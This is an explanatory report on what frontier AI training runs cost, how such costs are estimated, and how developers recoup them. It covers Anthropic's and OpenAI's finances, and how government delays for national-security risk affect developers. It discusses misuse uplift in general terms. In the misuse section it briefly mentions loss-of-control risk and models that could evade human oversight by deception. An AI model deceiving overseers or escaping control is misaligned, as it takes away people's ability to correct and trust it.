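# The cost of frontier AI training runs and the management of national security risk

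## What is a frontier training run, and which risks do governments want to manage?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train these models by feeding very large amounts of text, images and other data through a computer program while an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers to improve its output. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, and some estimates are far higher. Some of these models' capabilities, particularly in biology and computer security, would also help someone planning an attack. Governments have therefore begun to ask when a new model should be released to the public and who should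 be able to use it.

### How developers make a model and run it

Developers first gather text, code and images from across the internet. They then remove duplicates and some harmful material, and convert the rest into a form that a model can process.

Pre-training comes next. The model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units joined by connections, each with a number called a weight. A language model usually trains by predicting the next fragment of a text. When the prediction is wrong, the algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and it repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. The process takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of general information but makes a poor assistant. The weights are the valuable part, because anyone with a copy can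 run the model without having paid to train it.

In post-training, developers turn the base model into something people can use. They may show it worked examples of the behaviour they want, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and receives a score, and the algorithm strengthens whatever produced high scores. People can score the answers, or a program can do so where answers are checkable, as in mathematics or software. At this stage, developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests.

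Post-training used to take little computation. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) reported that fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much as pre-training. That figure is now out of date, because much of developers' progress since then has come from post-training, especially from "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in written steps before they answer. Reinforcement learning also uses chips inefficiently, since the model has to generate many attempts before any can be scored. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that each chip does useful work at a lower rate in reinforcement learning than in pre-training. The leading companies rarely disclose how they divide their computing, so post-training's current share is hard to determine.

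Inference means running the finished model for users. One request needs a tiny fraction of the computation that training needs, though reasoning models use more per answer than earlier models did. The cost of inference depends on the number of tokens, the small units of text, code or image that the model reads or writes, and many customers pay by the token.

Developers pay for pre-training and post-training once per model, apart from some further training when they update it, and this cost does not depend on how many people use the model. They pay for inference with every use. A developer that holds back a finished model therefore avoids the cost of serving it but recovers none of the training cost.

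Whether training or inference takes more computing depends on what is compared. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares one model's final pre-training run with everything users ever do with that model, and says inference can exceed training by several orders of magnitude. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that serving customers took only about 27% of Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026, based on the accounts in the company's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public. That figure compares six months of serving with six months of training, research and internal use, at a company that was busy building its next models.

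### Training compute, and what a "run" leaves out

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. A chip's performance is measured in FLOP per second, which is how fast it does these operations rather than how many it does in total.

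Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip that can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ in a week at full speed. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump later revoked, required developers to report to the government if a training run used more than 10²⁶ operations. Ten thousand A100s would need about a year at full speed to perform that many. In practice they would need longer, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. Denain and Wu assume that two Chinese developers achieve 15 to 35% of peak performance in pre-training, and at that rate the run would take roughly three to seven years. Developers finish in months by using more chips and faster ones.

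There is no agreed way to count the compute used in a training run. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, partly because developers repeat fine-tuning too often for anyone to keep re-measuring it. The European Union's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. The choice matters more now that post-training is no longer a negligible share of the total.

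A final training run is the single large computation that produces the released model, including its pre-training and post-training. It is a small part of a development programme. Before the final run, a company also pays for smaller experiments, synthetic data, failed runs, models it never releases, and salaries. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024, about 12% at the Chinese developer Z.ai and about 23% at MiniMax, also a Chinese developer. These estimates have wide error bars and cover only three companies, but the companies differ greatly in size and business model, and all three spent most of the money on finding out what to train.

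A data centre is a building full of chips, with the power and cooling to run them, and it serves many training runs and customers over several years. A typical one-gigawatt site needs about $38 billion up front and another $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Anthropic describes its computing capacity as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", so the same chips may train a model one month and answer customers' questions the next. The up-front sum is therefore not the price of a model. If a government blocks the release of a model, the developer loses the use of what it spent on that model but keeps the chips.

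### Misuse, and what it is not

Catastrophic misuse is a person's deliberate use of a model to cause mass harm, chiefly through biological or chemical weapons or large cyberattacks. The model's contribution, called uplift, is how much it raises that person's chance of success compared with other available tools, such as a search engine and a textbook. A model that only repeats information available in any library provides very little uplift, even if its output looks alarming.

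The biological worry is that AI models could help an attacker acquire the necessary laboratory skills. Much of the information an attacker needs about pathogens is already public, but people normally learn the laboratory skills through hands-on practice. Models have become good at supplying some of this practical knowledge. On a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts, and some systems can now advise a user in real time from video. Some experts think that the need for equipment and regulated materials, along with the difficulty of the procedures, would still stop most novices. Researchers cannot test this directly, because helping volunteers build a weapon might violate the treaties that ban such weapons, so they use harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models, not having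 established that the models would help novices but being unable to rule it out.

Chemical weapons raise a similar problem, though they are not contagious. The concern here extends to specialised design software. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 paper by Egan, Michaels and Withers from the Washington think tank CNAS, recounts that in 2022 researchers used AI to identify 40,000 potentially lethal molecules in under six hours. Identifying a molecule is still far from having a weapon, because somebody would have to make it. General-purpose models matter because they can increasingly operate such software for people who could not have used it themselves.

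A cyberattacker looks for flaws in software and writes code to exploit them, and doesn't need a laboratory to do it. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. By the end of 2025, both criminal groups and attackers linked to states were using general-purpose models, though until then the models had mostly made familiar attacks faster or more numerous. A cyberattack becomes catastrophic when it disables something like a power grid or a hospital network. Defenders can use the same ability to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them, so withholding a capable model from everyone also withholds it from defenders. In biology, withholding a model would similarly keep it from medical researchers.

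A model can also cause serious harm by accident, for example by inventing a drug dose or writing faulty code. Another risk is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Official documents often group these risks with deliberate misuse. President Biden's order covered models that could help non-experts make weapons or enable powerful cyberattacks, as well as models that could evade human oversight by deception, which requires no malicious user.

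The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Checking who a customer is helps considerably to prevent misuse. It is less effective against accidents, which honest customers can also cause, and it cannot prevent a model from causing damage inside the developer's own network before any customer has seen it.

### Why the state takes an interest

When a developer sells access to a model, both sides expect to gain, but the price doesn't reflect the risk to people outside the sale, who could die in an epidemic or lose their electricity. Economists call such an effect on outsiders an externality. Egan and colleagues describe the situation as "a public problem in private hands". They use the term "national security externalities" for effects on infrastructure, diplomacy or economic security that reach far beyond the company's own interests.

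Developers have some reason to be careful. A company whose model helped to cause a massacre would face lawsuits and disgrace, and the industry might face worse. Egan and colleagues cite nuclear power, where approvals of new American reactors stopped for more than 30 years after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, although nobody died at Three Mile Island. But this incentive is too weak, because a company can lose no more than it owns and much of the damage to the industry would fall on its competitors. A developer that spends months on extra testing also bears the whole cost of the delay, while everybody shares the benefit.

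Governments also know things that developers do not. Anthropic has worked since early 2024 with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, to assess what its models reveal about nuclear matters. A private company could hardly make that judgement alone. But the people who best understand how the models work are mostly employees of the companies that sell them. The state also has its own interests. It wants the same models for intelligence and defence, and it worries that domestic rules would give China the lead.

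### The trade-off

A government, or a developer acting voluntarily, can test a model for dangerous abilities before release, postpone the release, or give vetted users access before the public. These measures can prevent harm by leaving time to repair safeguards or patch software that the model could attack, and by keeping dangerous abilities from unvetted people. They also reduce the return on money already spent, because the developer sells less or sells later, while the training bill stays the same. If investors expect more such measures, they may spend less on the next model.

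Damage to future investment is harder to judge than the losses from delaying a model that already exists, whose owners can count the sales they missed. If a model is never built, nobody can inspect it or say how much good it would have done or whether it would have been dangerous.

It is unclear how strong the conflict is. Delay may hurt developers because they commit to computing capacity long before they know what they will earn from it, and they must pay for it whether or not the new model is on sale. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic can't cancel most of its largest contracts unless the supplier defaults or fails to deliver. But Anthropic also says that its customers want more computing than it has, so chips meant for a postponed model could serve an older one. The company delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s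 IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, and its revenue for the first half of 2026 was still 14 times that of a year before. A company growing this fast can afford a delay, but a weaker one might not survive it.

Historical examples do not settle the question either. Egan and colleagues partly blame heavy regulation for the fall in European organisations' share of notable AI models, from just under a fifth in 2021 to 5.2% in 2024. But the AI Act's rules on large models date from August 2024 at the earliest, so they can explain very little of that fall, though older laws may have contributed. Egan and colleagues also cite aviation as a case where regulation helped an industry. Its leaders asked for federal safety rules in the early twentieth century because the public was afraid to fly, and the business grew enormously under them. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because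 those rules made flying more attractive by protecting the passengers who paid for it, whereas a firm that buys a coding assistant gains almost nothing when the developer refuses to help a stranger with a pathogen.

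## What does a frontier training run cost, and does it cost twenty billion dollars?

Nobody outside the companies knows what the largest training run of 2026 cost. Public estimates put the most expensive runs to date in the hundreds of millions of dollars, and developers' budgets could cover a run costing a few billion. Figures of around twenty billion also circulate, but a search found no primary source for them, such as a company filing or a research group's estimate. Twenty billion is almost certainly too high for one final run, but it is close to other sums that developers do spend, including the price of the chips used for a leading run and the cost of a year of research at the largest companies. Confusing these sums with the cost of a run would exaggerate what a developer loses when a government delays a model.

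### Pricing a run by the chip-hour

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed public method for estimating training costs. The researchers work at Stanford University and Epoch AI, which tracks the computing behind AI. They started with a database of 796 notable models and kept those that ranked among the ten largest by training compute when released. The revised paper covers 41 such models, while *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024), a summary of the first version, gives up to 45. None is newer than December 2023, so the results are out of date, but the method is still sound.

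The method counts chip-hours. A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour, so a thousand chips running for a day use 24,000 chip-hours. The hard part is deciding what a chip-hour costs a company that owns the chip.

Cottier and colleagues start with the purchase price of a chip. They multiply it by about 1.64 to include the server and by another 1.23 to include the network connecting the servers. A $10,000 chip therefore costs about $20,000 once installed in a cluster.

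A training run doesn't use up all that money, since the chips are still there afterwards. It uses up the value that the chips lose while the run occupies them, and this is the amortised cost. Chips lose value mainly because newer ones do more work per dollar. Cottier and colleagues take the historical rate of that improvement and infer that a chip loses about 28% of its value in a year. If a run starts a year after the purchase, each chip enters it at 72% of its original price. The cost of the run is then:

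amortised cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

There are 8,760 hours in a year, so the middle term converts chip-hours into chip-years. The last term is the yearly rate of loss. It is slightly above 28% because the formula applies the starting rate throughout, even though the loss slows as the value falls.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer trains a model for 90 days on 10,000 chips that it bought a year earlier for $30,000 each, including installation, or $300 million in total. Each chip is now worth about $21,700 and loses value at about $7,000 a year. The run uses 21.6 million chip-hours, or nearly 2,500 chip-years, so its amortised cost is about $17 million, less than 6% of what the developer paid for the chips.

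Cottier and colleagues calculate the cost of electricity separately. They multiply the chip-hours by the chip's rated power, the fraction of that power it draws in practice, an allowance for cooling and other overheads, and the price of electricity. For a typical model in their sample, energy makes up 9% of the combined hardware and energy cost.

For GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, the method gives a cost of about $40 million for the final run. Buying the hardware for that run cost about $800 million, twenty times as much. Both figures are reasonable answers to what GPT-4 cost. The $800 million is what a company needed before it could start, and the $40 million is how much of that money the run used up.

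As a check, Cottier and colleagues also priced the runs at public cloud rental rates for chips. These costs were about twice as high on average, as they expected, because large developers own their chips or negotiate private terms. The growth rate hardly changed. Amortised costs grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016 (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9), and rental costs by a factor of 2.5. At the amortised rate, $40 million in March 2023 becomes about $1.1 billion at the start of 2027, which is the basis for their forecast of billion-dollar runs by then.

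Individual models lie well off this trend, which accounts for only 58% of the variation in costs (on a logarithmic scale). Some of the scatter may come from the models trained on Google's TPU chips. Google does not sell these chips, so Cottier and colleagues had to estimate what they cost to make. Without the TPU models, costs grow about threefold a year. The method also leaves out the data-centre building, its maintenance staff, purchased training data and loan interest, so the true costs were probably somewhat higher.

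### From the final run to the development bill

Cottier and colleagues also estimated the development cost of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra, and Meta's OPT-175B, an attempt to replicate GPT-3. Development cost covers everything a company spends to produce a model. They assumed that the total computing for each model was 1.2 to 4 times that of its final training run. For staff, they counted the contributors named in each model's technical paper, assumed that most had given it about a fifth of their time, and put typical pay at $330,000 a year including shares.

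On these assumptions, hardware made up 47 to 64% of the development cost, research staff 29 to 49%, and energy 2 to 6%. Hardware for the whole development of GPT-4 cost $90 million, which implies a total between $140 million and $190 million. The staff figures are the least certain. Google's paper on Gemini Ultra lists 941 contributors and OpenAI's on GPT-4 lists 284, but outsiders can only guess how much time each person spent on the model.

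The allowance for experiments now looks too small. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development computing in 2024, including about $500 million on all the final runs behind the models it released. Z.ai spent $216 million on research computing and MiniMax $141 million. Based on the final-run shares given earlier, the three companies spent between four and ten dollars on research computing for every dollar on final runs. Even MiniMax's ratio, the lowest of the three, is above the range that Cottier and colleagues assumed.

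The two studies measure slightly different things. Cottier and colleagues aimed to count only the experiments that led to one model, whereas Denain and Wu divided a company's total research computing by the number of models it released, so their figure includes basic research and abandoned projects. But a company has to recover the cost of its abandoned projects too, or it would go bankrupt.

Denain and Wu took the research spending of the two Chinese companies from their stock-market filings, and OpenAI's from an earlier Epoch AI estimate based on press reports. They worked out the cost of the Chinese final runs from training compute:

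cost = training compute ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × share of peak achieved) × price per chip-hour

A training run of 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in President Biden's order, would cost about $225 million. The assumed chip, Nvidia's H800, performs at most about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. At 25% of that peak, the run would need about 112 million chip-hours, at $2 each. Both the 25% and the $2 are within the assumed ranges.

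Small changes in what counts can change these shares a lot. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on a video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo models doesn't change the general result, but it lowers MiniMax's share from about 23% to about 12%. Denain and Wu treat 12% as a lower bound because they could not also exclude the research that went into those models.

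### What has happened since GPT-4

Cost estimates for individual models have become scarcer as the models have become more expensive. A chart in *The price of the frontier*, by the writer Dror Poleg, tracks the most expensive training run in Epoch AI's database up to July 2026. The record in the chart is in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4. It has about doubled each year, a little slower than the older trend.

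The slowdown may not be real, because a chart of known records omits any more expensive run that nobody has been able to estimate. Epoch AI acknowledges in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that there is only limited data after early 2025 on closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private. There appears to be no public estimate of training compute for any closed frontier model of 2026, and therefore no sound way to calculate the cost of one from its chip-hours.

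Company budgets are better documented. In 2024, OpenAI spent $5 billion on computing for research and, according to Epoch AI, $1.8 billion on inference, for a total of nearly $7 billion. Press reports put the figure for 2025 at $16 billion, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, has testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026. Anthropic started lower, spending $433 million on computing in 2023, but it spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI estimates that spending has grown about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

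OpenAI's computing power has grown faster than its spending, because chips keep getting better. The data centres it uses had a power capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts this into a roughly seventeenfold increase in computing power over the two years. It also finds that about half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went to research and half to inference.

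These budgets allow a rough estimate of what final runs cost, which nobody has published. If half of OpenAI's $16 billion went to research and training, and final runs took 10 to 23% of that $8 billion, the range that Denain and Wu found across their three companies, OpenAI spent roughly $0.8 to $1.8 billion on all its final runs in 2025. The same calculation for 2026 gives about $2.4 to $5.7 billion. It assumes that the split between research and inference has not changed and that final runs' shares from 2024 and 2025 still apply, and either assumption could be wrong. For example, reinforcement learning has grown quickly and could have raised the final run's share. Still, the forecast of a billion-dollar run by 2027 looks sound and may have come true early.

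### What twenty billion dollars would buy

The simplest way to spend twenty billion dollars on AI is to buy a data centre. Epoch AI puts the up-front cost at $38 billion per gigawatt, so twenty billion dollars would buy about half a gigawatt and leave nothing for operating costs.

That price comes from a model of a typical American site. Epoch AI separately estimated a cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a real transaction, in which investors committed $34.5 billion of debt to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems for Anthropic and another $15.2 billion to build data centres with a capacity of 1.43 gigawatts. That comes to as much as $45 billion per gigawatt, not counting any money the builders put in themselves. Twenty billion dollars buys roughly half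 a gigawatt at any of these prices.

The twenty billion figure may come from the purchase price of the hardware, although that is a guess. Cottier and colleagues found that this price rose by a factor of 2.5 each year for the largest runs. At that rate, starting from $800 million for GPT-4, it reaches twenty billion dollars in about September 2026. The confidence interval on the growth rate puts the date anywhere from early 2026 to the middle of 2027. Someone counting the whole cluster could therefore say in good faith that a leading run now costs twenty billion dollars, though training the model uses up only a small part of that sum.

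How much training the money buys depends heavily on how long the equipment lasts, because the purchase price is spread over its life. A useful unit is the gigawatt-year, which is one gigawatt of data centre running for a year. If the owner writes off the $38 billion purchase price evenly over five years, a gigawatt-year costs $7.6 billion plus $0.9 billion in operating costs, or $8.5 billion in total. Twenty billion dollars then buys about 2.4 gigawatt-years.

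| Years over which the owner writes off the site | Cost of one gigawatt-year | What $20 billion buys |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $13.6 billion | 1.5 gigawatt-years |
| 5 | $8.5 billion | 2.4 gigawatt-years |
| 7 | $6.3 billion | 3.2 gigawatt-years |

An even write-off is crude because it leaves out the cost of the capital tied up in the site and treats the building as wearing out as fast as the chips. Epoch AI's own model corrects both errors and still gives $8.5 billion a year, because the errors cancel out. The model gives about $13 billion a year if the computing equipment lasts three years and about $7 billion if it lasts seven, so the table is close enough for present purposes.

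A developer would probably struggle to spend all of this on one final run. Epoch AI finds economic reasons not to train for longer than about nine months. One is that a later run can use better chips and methods, and may overtake the earlier one. To use 2.4 gigawatt-years in nine months, a developer would need about 3.1 gigawatts devoted entirely to the run. Under the three-year write-off, which gives the highest price for computing and so the smallest run, it would still need about 2 gigawatts. OpenAI's entire capacity at the end of 2025 was 1.9 gigawatts, and it used about half of that to serve customers.

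It is very unlikely that any model on sale in 2026 had a final training run that cost twenty billion dollars. A run of that size is becoming physically possible, since outside forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic each to reach 5 or 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. But it would take up a large part of either company's computing for most of a year, at a time when customers want more than Anthropic can supply. At the chip prices in the example above, twenty billion dollars pays for about 9 × 10²⁷ operations, ninety times the threshold in the Biden order. If the cost of the largest run continues to grow by a factor of 2.4 a year from GPT-4's $40 million, it will reach twenty billion in 2030.

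Twenty billion dollars is far more plausible as the cost of developing a model generation than as the cost of a single training run. If half of the $50 billion OpenAI plans to spend in 2026 goes to research and training, that is $25 billion before salaries. Anthropic's computing bill was reportedly about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $6 billion in the second. Nearly $10 billion in the third brings the nine-month total to about $19 billion. If serving customers took 27% of that, as it did in the first half of the year, about $14 billion went to research, training and internal use.

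This reading depends on what counts as a generation, which nobody has defined. Both companies release several models a year, and one piece of research may improve all of them. An accountant could assign a year's research to the flagship model or divide it among five models, and the cost per model would change fivefold while total spending stayed the same. The figure was also much lower until recently. Epoch AI, working from press reports, estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research computing in 2025 and $9.7 billion in total, including salaries and the cost of serving customers.

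Twenty billion dollars is an outdated figure for a company's yearly computing bill. It falls between OpenAI's $16 billion for 2025 and the $50 billion it planned for 2026. At its rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic would spend $20 billion on computing in about six months. But these bills include inference, which customers pay for, so they overstate what a company has at stake in an unreleased model.

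### Amodei's forecasts

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known predictions about training costs, and people often quote them as if they described what happened. In April 2024 he estimated that a single run that year would cost close to a billion dollars. A few months later, in remarks quoted by the investment firm BOND, he said he thought training of ten-billion-dollar models could start sometime in 2025. In November 2024, according to Marketing AI Institute's summary, he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he guessed runs then cost about a billion dollars and would cost a few billion in 2025 and perhaps more than ten billion in 2026. For 2027 he expected companies to have ambitions to build hundred-billion-dollar training clusters.

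The forecasts for single models look too high if they refer to final runs. OpenAI's released models of 2024 and early 2025 cost about $500 million in total, so none of them can have cost a billion. In 2025, a run of "a few billion" would have taken most of Anthropic's research computing and a good part of OpenAI's. A ten-billion-dollar run in 2026 would need about 40% of what OpenAI probably has for research that year, well above any share that Denain and Wu found. This isn't proof, because a company might have trained a very large model and never released it.

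Amodei may have been including the cost of experiments and failed attempts, not just the cost of a single training run. By that measure, his figures of a few billion dollars in 2025 and more than ten billion in 2026 are about right for the two largest independent developers, and he seems to have judged well how fast budgets would grow.

Amodei's hundred billion dollars for 2027 refers to clusters, which a company can reuse, so comparing it with the ten billion for a model would wrongly suggest that training costs are about to rise tenfold in a year. A hundred billion dollars buys about 2.6 gigawatts at Epoch AI's price. OpenAI expects to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, which would cost at least $380 billion to build. Companies are therefore planning fleets as large as Amodei predicted, and larger. But a fleet is spread over many sites, and much of it serves customers.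 The roughly $50 billion of debt for Anthropic's systems, for instance, pays for equipment and buildings at five sites. OpenAI's plans don't show whether anyone will use a hundred billion dollars' worth of chips on one model in 2027.

Extrapolating any of these trends much further leads to absurd results. Lennart Heim, who studied computing governance at the Centre for the Governance of AI, warned that by around the mid-2030s the hardware for one frontier model could in theory cost more than the entire US economy produces in a year, as Fortune (2024) reported. Growth will have to slow before then. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15 to 20% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, so for a few years they can grow faster than the supply of chips by taking a larger share of it. After that, they can grow only as fast as the supply does. Epoch AI expects capital expenditure on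 AI, the money spent up front on chips, buildings and power, to approach a trillion dollars a year in 2026. To keep the leading developers' computing growing fourfold each year once their share can no longer rise, that spending would have to more than double annually, which Epoch AI considers feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

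## How does a developer earn the money back, and what does a delay cost it?

A model earns money when customers pay to use it. Part of that revenue pays for the inference, and the rest, the margin, goes towards the development cost. The payback window is the period, usually some months, in which a model earns most of its margin before better or cheaper models overtake it. A model pays for itself if:

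average weekly margin × weeks in the payback window ≥ development cost

A government that postpones a release can shorten that window by weeks. The delay may also lower the weekly margin if customers move to a rival while they wait. How much the developer loses depends mostly on how long the window is and whether it shifts with the release date.

### How each model can make money while the company loses it

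Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argue that their models are profitable even when their companies are not. As Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) summarise the reasoning in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, each model brings in enough to cover its own research and development, but the company spends more than that surplus on the next, bigger model. The company reports a loss because its annual accounts subtract the new model's development costs from the old model's sales.

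Suppose each model earns twice its cost in the year after its development, and each costs five times as much as the one before. A company spends $1 billion on its first model. In the second year that model earns $2 billion, but the company spends $5 billion on the next one and loses $3 billion. In the third year the second model earns $10 billion, but the company spends $25 billion on a third and loses $15 billion. The losses grow even though each model earns twice its cost. In general, if a model earns m times its cost and costs grow by a factor of g, the company's yearly result is (m − g) times the cost of the model it is selling, so it loses money whenever g is larger than m.

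If the company then holds its spending at $25 billion, it earns $50 billion in the fourth year, a profit of $25 billion. But it can only hold its spending steady if its rivals do the same. Otherwise they will soon have a better model, and the company's model will stop earning money. The argument also assumes that a model costing five times as much will bring in five times as much revenue. If the $25 billion model earned only $15 billion, the loss would wipe out the profits on both earlier models. The argument also requires m to be above 1, which depends on how much research one charges to each model and how long the model sells.

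### Did GPT-5 pay for itself?

Sevilla and colleagues tested the claim on GPT-5, which was OpenAI's flagship from 7 August 2025 until GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December. Epoch AI published their study with the newsletter Exponential View in January 2026 and revised it in March. OpenAI doesn't publish accounts for individual models, so Sevilla and colleagues treated everything the company sold in that period as one bundle.

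OpenAI's monthly revenue first passed $1 billion in July and had reached about $1.7 billion by the end of the year. Assuming smooth growth between those points, revenue for the four months was about $6 billion. According to press reports, OpenAI kept 33% of its 2025 revenue after paying for inference, which implies that it spent about $8.8 billion on inference against revenue of $13.1 billion. Sevilla and colleagues assigned the bundle a share of that spending in proportion to its revenue, added a little for other equipment, and arrived at roughly $4 billion. This leaves a gross profit of about $2 billion, or a gross margin of around 30% (90% confidence interval 25 to 45%). Free ChatGPT users accounted for 40 to 50% of the inference spending.

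Staff, marketing and administration cost another $1.7 billion, so OpenAI roughly broke even on running its models before it paid for any research. It also reportedly owed Microsoft about a fifth of its revenue under an earlier agreement.

There is no clear way to decide what GPT-5 cost to develop. Sevilla and colleagues counted only what OpenAI spent on research and development in the four months between the April release of o3, an earlier model, and the release of GPT-5. OpenAI spent about $5 billion in that period, then made a gross profit of $2 billion during GPT-5's four months as its flagship model. At that rate, GPT-5 would have needed ten months to recover the spending.

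The comparison is rough. It overstates GPT-5's revenue by counting all of OpenAI's, including money from subscribers who would have paid for an older model, and it overstates GPT-5's cost by counting research that will benefit later models. Counting only the final training run as a cost reverses the result. By the estimate in the previous section, all of OpenAI's final training runs in 2025 together probably cost between $0.8 billion and $1.8 billion, so GPT-5 earned back its final run, but probably not the cost of its development.

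The short lifetime also undermines Amodei's distinction between the model and the company. A model can be profitable while its developer loses money if sales grow a lot between the spending on the model and the revenue from it. OpenAI's revenue was tripling each year, which is only about 44% growth in four months. With so short a lag, whether GPT-5 paid for itself is nearly the same question as whether OpenAI's gross profit covered its research budget, which it did not.

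Sevilla and colleagues don't conclude that GPT-5 was a bad investment. A model that loses money can still attract customers and help its developer raise money from investors for the next one.

### Anthropic's accounts

Much better figures became available on 26 October 2026, when Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Anthropic took in $16,286 million in the first half of 2026 and spent $8,945 million on computing and infrastructure, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026). That spending was 55% of revenue, down from 201% a year earlier.

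Anthropic's operating loss was $693 million. It reported a net loss of $80.7 billion, but about $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge. TheWrap's *Anthropic Reveals $80.7 Billion Loss, $16.3 Billion in Revenue in IPO Filing* (2026) explains that the charge arose because Anthropic had issued debt and other instruments that convert into shares, and the shares had become more valuable.

Subtracting computing from revenue leaves $7.3 billion. This differs from the margin on serving customers because the computing bill also includes research, as the investment researchers at Sacra point out about the third-quarter figures. If serving customers took 27% of the bill, as Tom's Hardware calculated, it cost about $2.4 billion and left a gross profit of $13.9 billion, or 85% of revenue. That is far above the gross margin of around 40% that the company projected in December 2025. The 85% and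 40% figures may well count different things, so it is safer to treat $13.9 billion as an upper estimate and $7.3 billion as a lower one.

We can now repeat the GPT-5 test with Anthropic's numbers. The company spent $7.3 billion on computing in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. About $5 billion of that fell in the second half of the year. Even if all $5 billion went on developing the models that Anthropic sold in the next six months, the lower estimate of gross profit covers it. The upper estimate also covers all of the company's operating costs for that half-year, about $9.3 billion including salaries.

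Anthropic's models of early 2026 probably paid for themselves, although the company as a whole made a small operating loss. Amodei described this pattern. Anthropic's result depended on revenue rising from $3.4 billion in the second half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the next six months. OpenAI's revenue grew much more slowly while GPT-5 was on sale, and it also had many free users to serve.

Anthropic's quarter-on-quarter revenue growth has since slowed, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third (July to September), when revenue was $17 billion, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It blamed the loss mainly on the price of computing rented at short notice, on which it spent $5 billion, according to CNN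 Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). A $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations also contributed.

Anthropic tells investors that its success depends largely on continuing to develop the most capable models, and that "any failure to do so could adversely affect our business", as The Business Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) quotes it. Models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Without those models, Anthropic would have lost less than 80% of its revenue, because many customers move to the newest version when it appears and would otherwise have kept paying for the old one.

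### How long is the window?

Dean Ball, a policy writer and former White House adviser on AI, made the best-known case against delay. In June 2026, while the US government was limiting access to finished models, he wrote that developers recover a significant fraction of a model's enormous cost in the few months after its general release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. He argued that each week of delay is "eating into the narrow window that labs have to make their ..." (quoted in Willison, 2026). Ball had just announced that he was joining OpenAI, which stood to gain if the government accepted his argument. He gave no figures in the passage, but figures from other sources can be used to check his claim.

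Technical leads are short. Epoch AI's capability index combines many tests into a single score, and the median top-ranked model has held first place for only seven weeks. GPT-5 was OpenAI's flagship for 18 weeks, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months. Prices also fall quickly. Yeni Şafak reports a fivefold price cut by OpenAI in July 2026 and a 20% cut by Anthropic on its Opus models in September.

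A developer can keep selling after it loses first place, however. Anthropic's revenue rose by 47% in the third quarter of 2026, even though the company had what Mowshowitz calls "a rough patch" in the practical quality of its models. Users disliked several of its releases, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra impressed them. The weaker models may explain why growth slowed. Mowshowitz also mentions customers' problems with data retention and a possible seasonal dip, and Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raises the possibility that demand is nearing saturation. Nolan reports that price cuts on new versions and contractual discounts cost the company about $600 million between the second and third quarters. That is under 4% of the third quarter's revenue.

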